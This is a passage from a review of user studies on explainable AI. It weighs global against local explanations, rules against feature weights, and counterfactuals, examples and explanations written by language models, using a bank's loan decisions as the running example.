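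With global explanations, by contrast, people who already trusted machine learning to support decisions rated the predictions as even fairer, most clearly when they saw the list of weights. Some people who saw the weights commented on how the process worked, and the detail seems to have reassured them.

None of this measures preference, and a higher fairness rating doesn't always mean an explanation is better. If a prediction depends on race, an explanation that makes it look fair hides something the reader might want to know. A bank that chose the explanations that made its decisions seem fairest to customers could end up choosing the ones that conceal the most. Dodge and colleagues suggest using global explanations to assess the model as a whole and local ones to check individual cases, but they didn't test the combination.

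### Deciding whether to take advice

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) measured what people did instead of what they said. The 449 participants ran a lemonade stand in an online game. Each day they decided how many cups to make, based on the weather forecast and the price of lemons. They kept their profits, converted at 2 US cents per game coin. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number, and they could accept it or keep their own.

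The recommendations followed the same pattern for everyone, and only the wording differed. One group was told that the adviser was a human expert. The other four were told that it was an algorithm and received one of these explanations:

- none
- a "global" explanation, that the advice was based on data from lemonade stands over several years
- a "feature-based" explanation, which added the player's previous sales and market demand
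- a "performance-based" explanation, which added to the global text that the algorithm was 90% certain

On the first day of advice, 73% of people with the performance-based text accepted it, against an average of 57% for the other algorithm groups. The global and feature-based texts made no significant difference. After several days of perfect advice, the adviser told everyone to make ten cups on a day when nobody bought any. Acceptance then fell by 41% among people with no explanation, but by only 21% with the performance-based text and 16% with the feature-based text. Both differences from the group with no explanation were barely significant. The drop with the global text did not differ significantly from the drop with either of these longer texts.

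On the last day, participants said how much they would pay to keep the adviser. Those given no explanation would pay 1.0 coins on average, and those given any of the three types of explanation would pay about 1.8 coins (3.5 cents). The amounts did not differ significantly between the three types.

These results are weak evidence about whether people prefer global or local explanations, even though Ben David and colleagues present the study as a comparison of the two. The global text described the data behind the algorithm but not how the algorithm used it. The feature-based text named more sources of information, but it was the same every day. It did not explain why the adviser recommended six cups on one day and two on another, so it was not a local explanation by the definition used for the loan model. It was also longer, because it contained the whole global text.

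The experiment is more informative about how little an explanation has to contain. People offered noticeably more for the same advice when it came with one general phrase about past data, which was close to a placebic explanation.

### Assessing and improving a model

An explanation of one loan refusal is less useful to a developer, because a mistake in one case may not show what is wrong with the model. But a single list of weights for the whole model can also hide patterns. If a bank rejects half of its unsuccessful applicants for low income and half for debts, an average over all of them would describe neither group well.

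Some global explanations summarise many local ones. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which calculates local feature weights for many cases and groups the cases whose features rank in a similar order. For each group, it shows one typical set of weights and the number of cases. The older SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, selects a few local explanations that together cover the important features, but doesn't show how many cases each one represents.

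Ibrahim and colleagues showed 55 credit-modelling practitioners two summaries of a model of credit applications, one from GAM and one from SP-LIME, without naming the methods, and asked which would let them improve the model more intuitively. The answers split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference, so only about 37 people chose a method. With so few, the true share in favour of GAM among people with a preference could be anywhere between about a third and two thirds. Both summaries were global, so the result can't show whether practitioners would have preferred local explanations.

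*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of experts who use a model's predictions disagreed on whether to add global explanations to local ones. In some studies, adding global explanations improved understanding and kept people from trusting the model too much. In others, it increased their workload without improving their performance.

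The survey links this disagreement to the task. Global explanations helped people decide whether to accept a prediction when the data's connection to the outcome was hard to see, as in predicting whether someone would reoffend. They did not help when people could check the explanation against the source, for example by reading a text and finding the words the model had relied on. Predicting loan repayment is more like predicting reoffending, so a loan officer who must accept or overrule hundreds of predictions might benefit from a global explanation, even if a refused applicant would rather read about their own case.

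### Do people want both?

Several of the legal experts' suggestions for a better explanation combined types, including one to show global and local explanations together. Another expert preferred only local explanations in text form. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a study of a model that warns when a hospital patient may deteriorate, clinicians preferred to see several types of explanation at once. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gave people both explanations of single images and a global picture of the model, then asked which they had based their trust on. Roughly equal numbers relied on each.

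*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether having both kinds of explanation makes a difference, using a program that recommends computer-science papers. The global explanation was a sidebar with the 80 terms that counted most in the recommendations. The local explanation showed two to four terms behind the choice of one paper. Users could raise or lower the weight of any term to change the recommendations.

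In the first of two experiments, 15 researchers used the program with only the global explanation and with only the local one, in either order. Another 15 had both from the start. After spending up to 15 minutes improving their recommendations, they rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. People with both explanations felt better able than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030) to say how the program should change to give more relevant results. They also wanted the local explanations to stick more closely to the most important terms (p = 0.038). Radensky and colleagues suggest that people value variety when the local terms are their only way of adjusting the program, but want consistency when they have the sidebar.

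None of these differences was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

The participants' behaviour and comments suggest that they used the global explanation more. Nine of the 30 mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, while only one mentioned not using the global one. People who had only local explanations opened them 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for people who had both kinds. However, the version with both allowed only one local explanation to be open at a time, which may have discouraged people from opening more. In the comments, four people said they used the global terms to avoid a bias towards particular authors or topics, while two said they used the local terms to find out why the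 program had recommended an unexpected paper.

The second experiment was meant to confirm the advantage of having both. Another 30 researchers received ready-made recommendations on a set topic. They judged which of six papers were relevant, guessed which of three others the program would rank last, and rated whether they could explain how to update the program. Global explanations, local explanations and both together did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The average rating was 4.83, compared with 5.36 for the similar question in the first experiment. Perhaps people found it harder to suggest changes to recommendations on a topic they hadn't chosen.

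Radensky and colleagues found that, on one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer to spot irrelevant papers than people with only one. But this analysis was unplanned and covered only 22 people, and a follow-up study with time limits did not support the finding. So neither the benefit of having both explanations nor the slowdown has been confirmed.

The heart-disease study also compares both scopes with one, because its global explanation included the local rule. Readers found the explanation much wordier when the full list was added to the patient's rule, but their ratings of its completeness and understandability hardly changed. Experts considering what an explanation should contain often ask for both scopes, but neither study shows that people who receive both rate them clearly higher than just one.

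This is a reason for the bank to send the applicant a local explanation and offer the global one on request. The bank could then count how many applicants open the global explanation and ask them whether they learned anything from it that they had wanted to know. Loan officers and developers need the global explanation from the start because they have to judge the whole model, not just one of its decisions.

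## Do people prefer rules or feature weights?

Researchers have seldom asked people to choose between rules and feature weights. In a 2018 study, 21 of 26 students preferred rules for explaining single predictions, while medical experts in a 1993 study preferred weights. Most other comparisons test how well people use each form, for instance to predict a model's decisions, and which form works better depends on the data and the task. None of these studies asked people to choose between a global set of rules and a global list of weights, so the evidence relevant to the bank's two-condition rule and its list of three weights is about how well people use each form.

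### Early comparisons

*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules learned by a decision-tree program because they found them too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, which gave a weight for every feature and separated the features that supported the conclusion from those that opposed it. Because the experts complained about length, they may have wanted more facts about the patient rather than numerical weights. Respondents in Ramon and colleagues' study also mostly preferred six features to three.

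Two studies from 2011 compared ways of writing down rules. The same rules can appear as a tree, a list of if-then statements, or a decision table, which sets out combinations of conditions in a grid.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested how well inexperienced users performed. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered questions less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as the models grew, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) later found a clear link between a decision tree's complexity and how hard it was to use.

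Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) instead showed 100 students pairs of models, some of them trees and some rule lists, and asked which was easier to understand. The students favoured trees over rule lists. They also found larger models easier to understand when the data was about labour relations, which the researchers expected them to know something about, but favoured smaller ones when it was about contact lenses, which they probably knew little about. The researchers suggest that extra steps can make a decision clearer to someone who knows the subject.

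Studies that measure performance therefore reach different conclusions about model size from studies that ask for opinions. A larger model takes more work to apply, so people tested on it make more errors and take longer, while people who are only asked which model is clearer don't have to apply it.

### Anchors against LIME

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors and compared them with LIME, their own earlier method. They measured both performance and preference among 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course.

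The students worked with one model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and another that predicts whether someone will reoffend. For each model, they looked through 10 predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for 10 new people. They repeated this test after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. Students who had LIME for one model had anchors for the other. The students then did a similar test with a model that answers questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

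| | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Correct when answered, LIME | Correct when answered, anchors | Seconds each, LIME | Seconds each, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 79% | 62% | 90% | 87% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 63% | 45% | 73% | 96% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
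| First picture | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students were faster with anchors in every test and usually more accurate when they answered, but they answered much less often. Multiplying the average answer rate by the average accuracy gives a rough estimate of how students would do on 100 new people in the income test. With one LIME explanation, a student would predict about 61 correctly and 28 wrongly, and skip 11. With one anchor, a student would predict 43 correctly and none wrongly, and skip 57. Anchors are better if avoiding mistakes matters most, but students would give more correct answers with LIME. With one explanation of the reoffending model, students were equally accurate with both methods and answered more than twice as often with LIME.

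Letting students skip questions favors anchors, because an anchor's conditions show when to skip, while LIME users often misjudged which new cases were similar enough for an explanation to apply. Without that option, the anchor users would have had to guess on most questions.

At the end, 21 of the 26 students said they preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. The preference for anchors is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002 against an even split), but with so few people, the true share of similar students who prefer anchors could be between about 61% and 93%.

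The students voted after about an hour of predicting models' decisions, which anchors make easier, and many said that applying an anchor was simpler than combining LIME's weights. A refused applicant doesn't have to predict what the bank will decide about other people, so this advantage may matter less to them. Anchors also become long when a case is close to the model's cut-off. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues needed nine conditions to explain a prediction that almost any change would have reversed, and they concede that LIME may be preferable there. The invented loan applicant is one point short of approval, and the local rule for that refusal needs all three features.

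### Do people prefer short rules?

If people like anchors because they are short, they should also prefer short rules to long ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in which 390 people gave 2,958 judgments. They used software to learn rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. They then paired short rules with longer ones that applied to about the same number of cases.

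One rule for the mushroom data classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. Another classifies it as poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule covers more than 2,100 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, so the extra conditions add almost no accuracy or coverage.

In the first experiment, people read 158 pairs of rules and said which rule in each pair was more plausible, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a plausible rule as one that a user is likely to accept, so the ratings measure preference. They used Kendall's τ to correlate preference with rule length. It is 0 if length makes no difference and positive if people favour longer rules.

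| Subject | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of life | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no clear difference for the other two subjects. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only 10 pairs of rules, so a few persuasive long rules could have produced much of the effect. The analysis also treats the 250 judgments as independent, even though they came from 84 people.

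Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested several possible reasons. One was that people misread "and". Each condition added with "and" narrows a rule, but in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is either, so a reader might think that a rule about applicants with low income and high debts covers both groups. To check this, they repeated the experiment with test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could never all be true. Only people who understood why that rule was useless could take part. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (τ = 0.28).

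Misreading "and" may therefore explain part of the preference. But the new questions also raised the entry quiz's failure rate from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the people who remained may have differed from the original participants in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

Another possible reason is that people pay too little attention to the number of cases behind a rule. The researchers showed some participants each film rule's support (how many films it covered) and confidence (how often it was right). In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). That one-point difference is far smaller than the second figure's margin of error, which is about 13 points. These participants favoured rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24), but their preferences had no significant correlation with support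 (τ = −0.08). Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, so showing both figures would make longer rules more attractive.

A single convincing condition could also make a rule more appealing. The researchers asked other people how relevant each condition seemed, then compared the most relevant condition in each rule. People preferred the rule whose top condition seemed more relevant when the rules were about cities (τ = 0.31), films (0.22) and mushrooms (0.11), but not traffic accidents. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. The researchers also suspected that people favour rules that mention familiar things, but found no significant effect when they estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles.

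None of the participants were experts or had to use the rules, but the results make it hard to believe that people choose rules over weights simply because rules are shorter. The results also suggest that the bank could make its rule more persuasive by adding a condition that looks relevant, even if it doesn't improve the rule.

### Predicting a model from global rules or weights

In 2026, Rawshan and colleagues ran the closest test of the bank's choice, comparing a global decision tree with a global set of weights. One model classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the other classified wines as low or high quality, each with six features.

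They began by asking 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they used both forms. Participants predicted the model's decision for a given case, and then tried to reverse a decision by changing one feature. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| | Predicting the decision | Reversing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rough arithmetic: multiply the largest values by their weights and add | Work out how far the total must move and divide by one feature's weight |
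| Weights | Impression: recall which way each feature pushes and see whether its value is high or low | Push an influential feature until the decision seems likely to change |
| Rules | Trace the path through the tree, one question at a time | Move a value across the threshold of one question on the path |
| Either | | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

They then tested 340 people online, who each saw rules, weights or a mix of the two. Everyone made 40 predictions, and learned after each one what the model had decided, before trying to reverse 40 decisions. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, when people had to rely on memory. These are the main differences between the two forms:

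| | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: correct predictions, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: correct predictions, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: decisions successfully reversed | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% correct predictions. Rules and weights did not differ significantly in reversing decisions about mushrooms. Neither the size of the tree nor the number of weights had a significant effect.

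Rawshan and colleagues give two likely reasons why rules did well on mushrooms. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree, and the features of mushrooms relate to the model's decisions in less regular ways. A tree can treat a feature differently depending on the answer to an earlier question, while a weight has to shift the decision in the same direction for every case.

### Why rules were harder to remember

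When the explanation was hidden, accuracy with rules fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. With weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference.

To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall which feature comes first, its threshold, which branch to follow and what the next question is. One participant compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. The same feature can also appear twice with different thresholds, which makes them easier to confuse. A mistake at any question can lead to the wrong answer, so the risk grows with each question. For example, someone who has a 90% chance of remembering each question correctly has a 73% chance of remembering three in a row.

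Forgetting details matters less with weights than with rules, because people can forget the numbers and still remember whether each feature helps or hurts. Someone who has seen the bank's weights may recall only that income helps and that debts and missed payments hurt, which is enough to judge a clear case. Participants could also adjust their impression of how much a feature counts each time they learned the model's actual decision.

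However, the steady accuracy with weights does not prove that people had memorised them. For mushrooms, people who could see the weights were right only 65.6% of the time, so their accuracy may have had little room to fall when the weights were removed. People could also have learned part of what they knew from the feedback alone, and the experiment had no group without explanations to test this.

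### Why rules were worse for reversing decisions

A tree's exact thresholds can mislead someone who wants to know how to reverse a decision, because the tree only approximates the model. For example, if the refused applicant raised their income from 3 to 3.1, the bank's two-condition rule would no longer apply to them, but their score would be only 1.2 and the bank would still refuse.

Something similar probably happened with the wine model. Rawshan and colleagues found that people with rules made more cautious changes, likely because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. In the researchers' simulations, crossing a threshold in the tree was very ineffective at reversing the wine model's decisions, and larger changes worked better. The 90% agreement between each explanation and the model doesn't cover the altered cases people created, so some people who failed may have understood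 the tree perfectly.

### Preferences that come from a model

In the mixed condition, each trial showed people either rules or weights at random, so nobody chose between them. Rawshan and colleagues nevertheless report a consistent choice of rule-based strategies. That choice comes from CoXAM, a computer model of how people reason, which the researchers fitted to each participant's answers. CoXAM simulates what a person remembers and selects strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time needed.

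For wine, relying on impressions of the weights was slightly more accurate than tracing the tree, but CoXAM usually traced the tree because the estimated time was shorter (9.1 seconds versus 11.1). These times depend partly on the researchers' assumptions, such as one second to read an item and two seconds for a calculation. CoXAM closely reproduced people's average accuracy at prediction (a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions), but a different mix of strategies might have produced similar accuracy.

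Even if participants relied mostly on rules, that would not show they preferred them. Someone may follow a rule because it is quick to use but still want the feature weights as an explanation. The researchers also asked the 24 think-aloud participants about their preferences, but focused their analysis mainly on how these participants reasoned.

The results also apply only to global weights. In *CoAX*, a companion study, 20 students thought aloud while they used explanations of single predictions. Those who saw local feature weights all came to use the same strategy of adding up the bars for and against each outcome, often looking only at the longest. This is easier than using global weights because the software has already multiplied each weight by the feature's value. In the loan example, the applicant only has to notice the two contributions of −2. Other students saw how important each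 feature was but not whether it counted for or against an outcome. They used three different strategies, and some became confused and ignored the explanation.

### Rules and weights in text and graphics

Software usually presents rules in words and local weights as a bar chart, so a study that compares the two may be comparing text with graphics. Delaunay's 2024 thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, describes an experiment that separated the type of explanation from its format. A version of the experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in 2025, but the figures here are from the thesis.

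Delaunay's team explained individual predictions with LIME weights, anchors or counterfactuals, and presented each type as both a bulleted list and a bar chart. In the chart of an anchor, each bar showed how much a condition added to the rule's confidence. For one person, a family history of obesity predicted obesity with 50% confidence. Adding an age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71%, and adding a lack of exercise raised it to 90%.

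The 280 participants worked with a model that predicts obesity or one that predicts reoffending. Each model had six groups, one for each combination of explanation type and presentation, and a control group without explanations, with 20 participants per group. For each of four people, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and ticked the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their prediction.

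Delaunay scored precision, the share of ticked features that were in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's features that people ticked. For the obesity model, precision was highest with rules, with a median of about 0.9. It was a little above 0.5 with weights and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than in the control group. People who had rules for the obesity model also felt they understood its predictions best, but this difference did not appear for the reoffending model or in the final questionnaire.

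A high precision score shows that people accepted the listed features as the full answer, but not that they could predict the model's next decision. Explanations that look complete get high scores more easily. A counterfactual names only what would have to change, so people reasonably assumed that the model had used other features and ticked those too.

With rules and weights for the obesity model, people had higher recall when they read text, but with counterfactuals they did better with a chart. Charts also made people more confident in their final predictions about obesity. Comparing written rules with a chart of weights would have mixed the effect of the explanation type with the effect of its presentation.

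The closest measure of preference in Delaunay's experiment is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, since Delaunay did not ask people to choose between explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly by explanation type or presentation for either model. With about 40 people per type for each model, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest preference.

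Some comments suggest that participants wanted information that the other type of explanation provides. One participant who was given rules asked for "more information on which specific characteristics had the most weighting". Another, who was given feature weights, didn't understand why the model kept using different criteria for different people, which a global set of rules might have explained.

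### Why neither form wins everywhere

Earlier research is just as divided. Rawshan and colleagues point out that anchors did better than LIME in the 2018 study, but that in a broader test by Hase and Bansal, LIME helped people predict a model's behavior better than rules did. Another large study found decision trees easier to use than a weighted model, while a study in which people edited text found weights more useful.

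Part of the reason is that a model can suit one form better than the other. Three weights describe the invented loan model exactly, while a tree would need many questions to come close. Suppose the bank instead counted a short credit history against applicants over 30 but ignored it for younger ones. A tree could show this with one extra question, but a single weight for credit history would be too harsh on young applicants, too lenient on older ones, or both. The choice of model can therefore bias a study that uses only one model towards rules or weights.

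The task also matters. A rule that states where it applies helps people who are allowed to skip uncertain cases, but anyone who has to judge every case needs an explanation that covers all of them. Someone who wants to reverse a decision needs to know how much to change, and a threshold from an approximate rule can mislead them.

Even in careful studies, differences between rules and weights may come from how they are presented. Rawshan and colleagues drew the rules as a tree diagram and put the weights in a table beside bars that showed whether each value was high or low. The bars helped people who relied on impressions. The experiments with SHAP charts showed that changing only how an explanation is drawn can change how well people do.

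Some of the bank's readers need to remember an explanation more than others do. An applicant can keep the refusal letter and reread the rule, so it matters little if the rule is hard to remember. A loan officer who learns about the model in a training session and then assesses applications without the explanation would probably remember more from the weights than from a rule, provided the model is close to a weighted sum.

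## Do people prefer counterfactuals, examples or written accounts?

People have not consistently preferred counterfactuals to feature weights. In a 2020 study, people strongly preferred examples as explanations of how a model classified images, sounds and heartbeats, but preferred highlighted words for text. In three studies from 2024 and 2025, people chose accounts written by language models over pictures or template text. In most of these comparisons, the preferred explanation also contained more information or was easier to read, so its type may not be why people preferred it.

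### Counterfactuals and plain reasons

In Ramon and colleagues' choice experiment, counterfactuals lost to feature lists after granted loans but not after refusals, though the two forms also differed in graphics and numbers. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, avoided that problem by writing every explanation as one sentence. They tested three types, which would read like this for the invented loan:

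- plain: "Because you have missed two payments, the bank refused the loan."
- counterfactual: "If you had missed one payment, the bank would have approved the loan."
- complex counterfactual: "Even if your income had been 3.5, with debts of 1.1 the bank would still have refused the loan."

In the last sentence, the higher income alone would have secured the loan, but the higher debts cancel it out.

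The researchers, at Bielefeld University, recruited 280 people online and assigned each one type of explanation. Everyone rated eight explanations of a model that sorts borrowers by credit risk. Each explanation named one to three features. Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They could answer "definitely yes", "rather yes", "rather not", "definitely not" or "I don't know". The table shows the approximate share who answered yes to each of two questions. Answers to the other three followed similar patterns.

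| | Plain | Counterfactual | Complex counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Detailed enough | 40% | 40% | over 50% |

The counterfactuals therefore had a small lead on understandability and none on detail. The complex counterfactuals led on detail, probably partly because they were longer, since each needs at least two features. Across all types, about 35% of people found one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. If only the number of features mattered, an average of about 48% of people would find types with one to three features detailed enough, compared with 55% for a type with two or three.

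Plain explanations became more understandable with each added feature, while counterfactuals stayed about the same and complex counterfactuals became harder to understand. This matters for the choice experiment because its model was based on the assumption that extra features were worth the same in a list as in a counterfactual.

Liedeker and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their percentages are not fully consistent. They report that more than 80% of people found explanations with two features understandable, yet the best combinations of explanation type and number of features reached only about 75%. The plain sentences named LIME's top-ranked features but not their weights, so the study did not compare counterfactuals with a chart of weights.

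*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) did include weights, along with a decision tree. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short passages, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. One group saw no explanations, and seven others each saw a different type. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so poor software did not put any type at a disadvantage. People rated counterfactuals, similar past cases and sentences naming the most relevant feature as more explanatory than a table of probabilities (p < 0.01), but such a table gives no reasons, so it is a weak comparison. The main findings do not include an advantage for these three types over the weights or the tree, though with about 36 people per group the study could have missed a moderate one.

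### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual for the refused applicant would be "Even if your income had been 3.4, the bank would still have refused." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested whether people want such a sentence to name a second feature, as in "because you have missed two payments". The software picks the feature whose influence on the decision grows most as the first feature changes.

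In the first of two experiments, 15 people each read 32 loan cases, half granted and half refused. For each case, they chose which of two semi-factuals would be more useful feedback for the customer. They chose the longer one 69% of the time for granted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones.

Both options were semi-factuals and followed a simple sentence pattern, so neither the explanation type nor fluent writing can account for the result. The added content can, but the experiment doesn't show why people liked it. They may have wanted to know about that particular feature, or they may have liked any sentence that gave a reason. A third version with a placebic reason, such as "because of our lending criteria", would have helped to separate these possibilities.

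The second experiment, with another 15 people, compared two bare semi-factuals of equal length. Both changed the same feature, but one changed it much more. People chose the larger change 69% of the time for granted loans and 81% for refused ones, so they responded to content even when length was equal. The researchers suggest that people may sense that another feature is at work. A simpler reason is that the larger change is more informative. A customer who learns that the bank would have lent $65,000 can usually work out that it would also have lent $30,000.

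With only 15 participants, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how similar each person's answers were. The participants made 240 choices about granted loans in each experiment. If any two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 96 independent choices, and 69% would still be clearly above half. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 28, and the result would be borderline.

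Neither experiment compared semi-factuals with counterfactuals, rules or weights, but the paper cites user studies by Kenny and Huang (2023) that support semi-factuals after good outcomes and counterfactuals after bad ones. Those findings fit the results of the choice experiment.

### Examples and the type of data

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) found the largest preferences for any explanation type. They recruited 455 people through Mechanical Turk for four studies, one for each kind of data, and collected 4,970 valid choices. For each question, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations picked at random, and chose the better explanation.

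An example explanation consisted of the training cases that the neural network processed most similarly to the new case. The other methods marked parts of the input. They included LIME, SHAP, anchors, saliency maps and Grad-CAM++. The last two use the network's internal computations, as GradCAM does.

| Data | Methods compared with examples | Preferred method | Chosen when available |
|---|---|---|---|
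| Photographs of objects | LIME, anchors, SHAP, saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ | examples | 89.6% |
| Spoken words | SHAP, saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ | examples | 70.9% |
| Heartbeat recordings | SHAP, saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ | examples | 84.8% |
| Positive and negative tweets | LIME, anchors, SHAP | LIME | 70.4% |

The studies differed in the methods they tested as well as the type of data. LIME won for text but was not tested on sounds or heartbeats, because adapting it would have been difficult. The methods that were tested on them had to be adapted, and two were designed for images. Examples needed no adaptation, since the software could plot other recordings in the same way as the new one.

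Examples also suit people who can't interpret the data. Few people know what a highlighted stretch of a heartbeat recording means, but anyone can see that two recordings look alike. With text, readers already understand the words, so highlighting the important ones is directly informative, while other tweets may have little in common with the one in question. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model classifies a tweet about cooking with a stepfather as positive, and the examples are tweets about jogging, shopping and a glee club party. The anchor is no more helpful, since its rule is the single word "with".

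Examples also had the advantage of adding new material. Three photographs of ships next to a photograph of a ship are good evidence that the model's answer is right, even though they don't show which part of the picture it used. People asked for the better explanation of a prediction may have chosen the one that best confirmed it. The study held the input and the prediction constant, but not the amount of information.

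Two years later, Silva and colleagues also found that people rated examples well, this time in a text-based task. Their participants saw three short past cases with the answers. However, they report that examples were rated higher than probabilities, which doesn't confirm that people prefer examples to highlighted features. Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't test data in tables, such as loan applications, and a refused applicant would find it harder to compare two files full of numbers than two photographs.

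People can also prefer the explanation with more material when both are of the same type. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), people compared explanations that used text from the document as evidence for the model's classification. When two explanations were of similar quality, people found the one with more evidence more reasonable. People may therefore choose an explanation of any type partly because it is longer.

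### Written accounts for students

Language models make it harder to compare written explanations with other types, because they can add material to an explanation while also making it easier to read. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so fluency is a confound. Even when a study gives the prose and a chart the same content, people may choose the prose because it reads well rather than because they prefer written explanations.

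Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models in *iLLuMinaTE* to turn the output of LIME and two counterfactual methods into feedback for students. The prompts drew on theories of how people explain things to each other. According to one theory, people explain an event by pointing to what was unusual about it.

The researchers asked 114 students to imagine that they were taking three online courses and that a model had predicted whether they would pass. For each prediction, students chose between four explanations. A language model had written three of them, and the fourth, the base explanation, presented the original method's output in a template. All four had a short text and a graph.

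Students chose one of the language model's explanations 89.5% of the time. However, these made up three of the four options, so students choosing at random would have done so 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to choices between four options, gives a rough idea of how a single written explanation would do against the base. If the three have equal strength s and the base has a strength of 1, then

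3s ÷ (3s + 1) = 0.895

This gives s ≈ 2.8, so one written explanation would beat the base 2.8 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 74% of the time. This assumes that each added option draws votes from all the others in proportion to their share. If students saw the three written explanations as near copies and first decided whether they wanted the base, the share would stay close to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, so students do prefer written explanations to the base, but the preference may be weaker than 90% suggests.

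The explanations also differed in content, not only in wording. The LIME version listed features such as "StdTimeBetweenSessions", which it defined as the standard deviation of the time between sessions. One of the counterfactual versions gave 0.017 as the new value for clicks on problems in week 5, which a student could hardly act on. The language model addressed the student as "you", described their weak points and recommended topics to study in the coming weeks. It could do this because the researchers had given it the course syllabus, which the base explanations did not use.

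Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the content "differs greatly" between methods and that the presentation may have influenced students. The study therefore can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of the added advice. The advice probably mattered, because students ranked usefulness and help in deciding what to do as the two most important of five criteria.

The theories seem to have mattered less. The researchers found no significant differences in ratings between the theory-based versions, and one of the study's six versions used only a general instruction to reason step by step. In all six, the language model finished by shortening its report into friendly, practical feedback. A template that used the same syllabus and offered the same advice would have been a fairer comparison.

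### Text or a picture with the same content

In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to match the content of the explanations they compared. They explained graph neural networks, which classify the points in a network, such as papers linked by citations or users who answer each other's questions. A common explanation for such a model is a drawing of a subgraph, a small piece of the network typical of a class. The researchers instead had a language model write a global rule for each class. One rule classifies users as inactive if at least half of the users they are directly linked to are inactive and their own features resemble those of a typical inactive user.

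The researchers showed 60 people with some knowledge of machine learning five pairs of explanations, each with one text and one picture. A picture of dots and lines can't show features, such as the keywords in a paper, so the researchers removed them from the text to make both explanations describe only the links.

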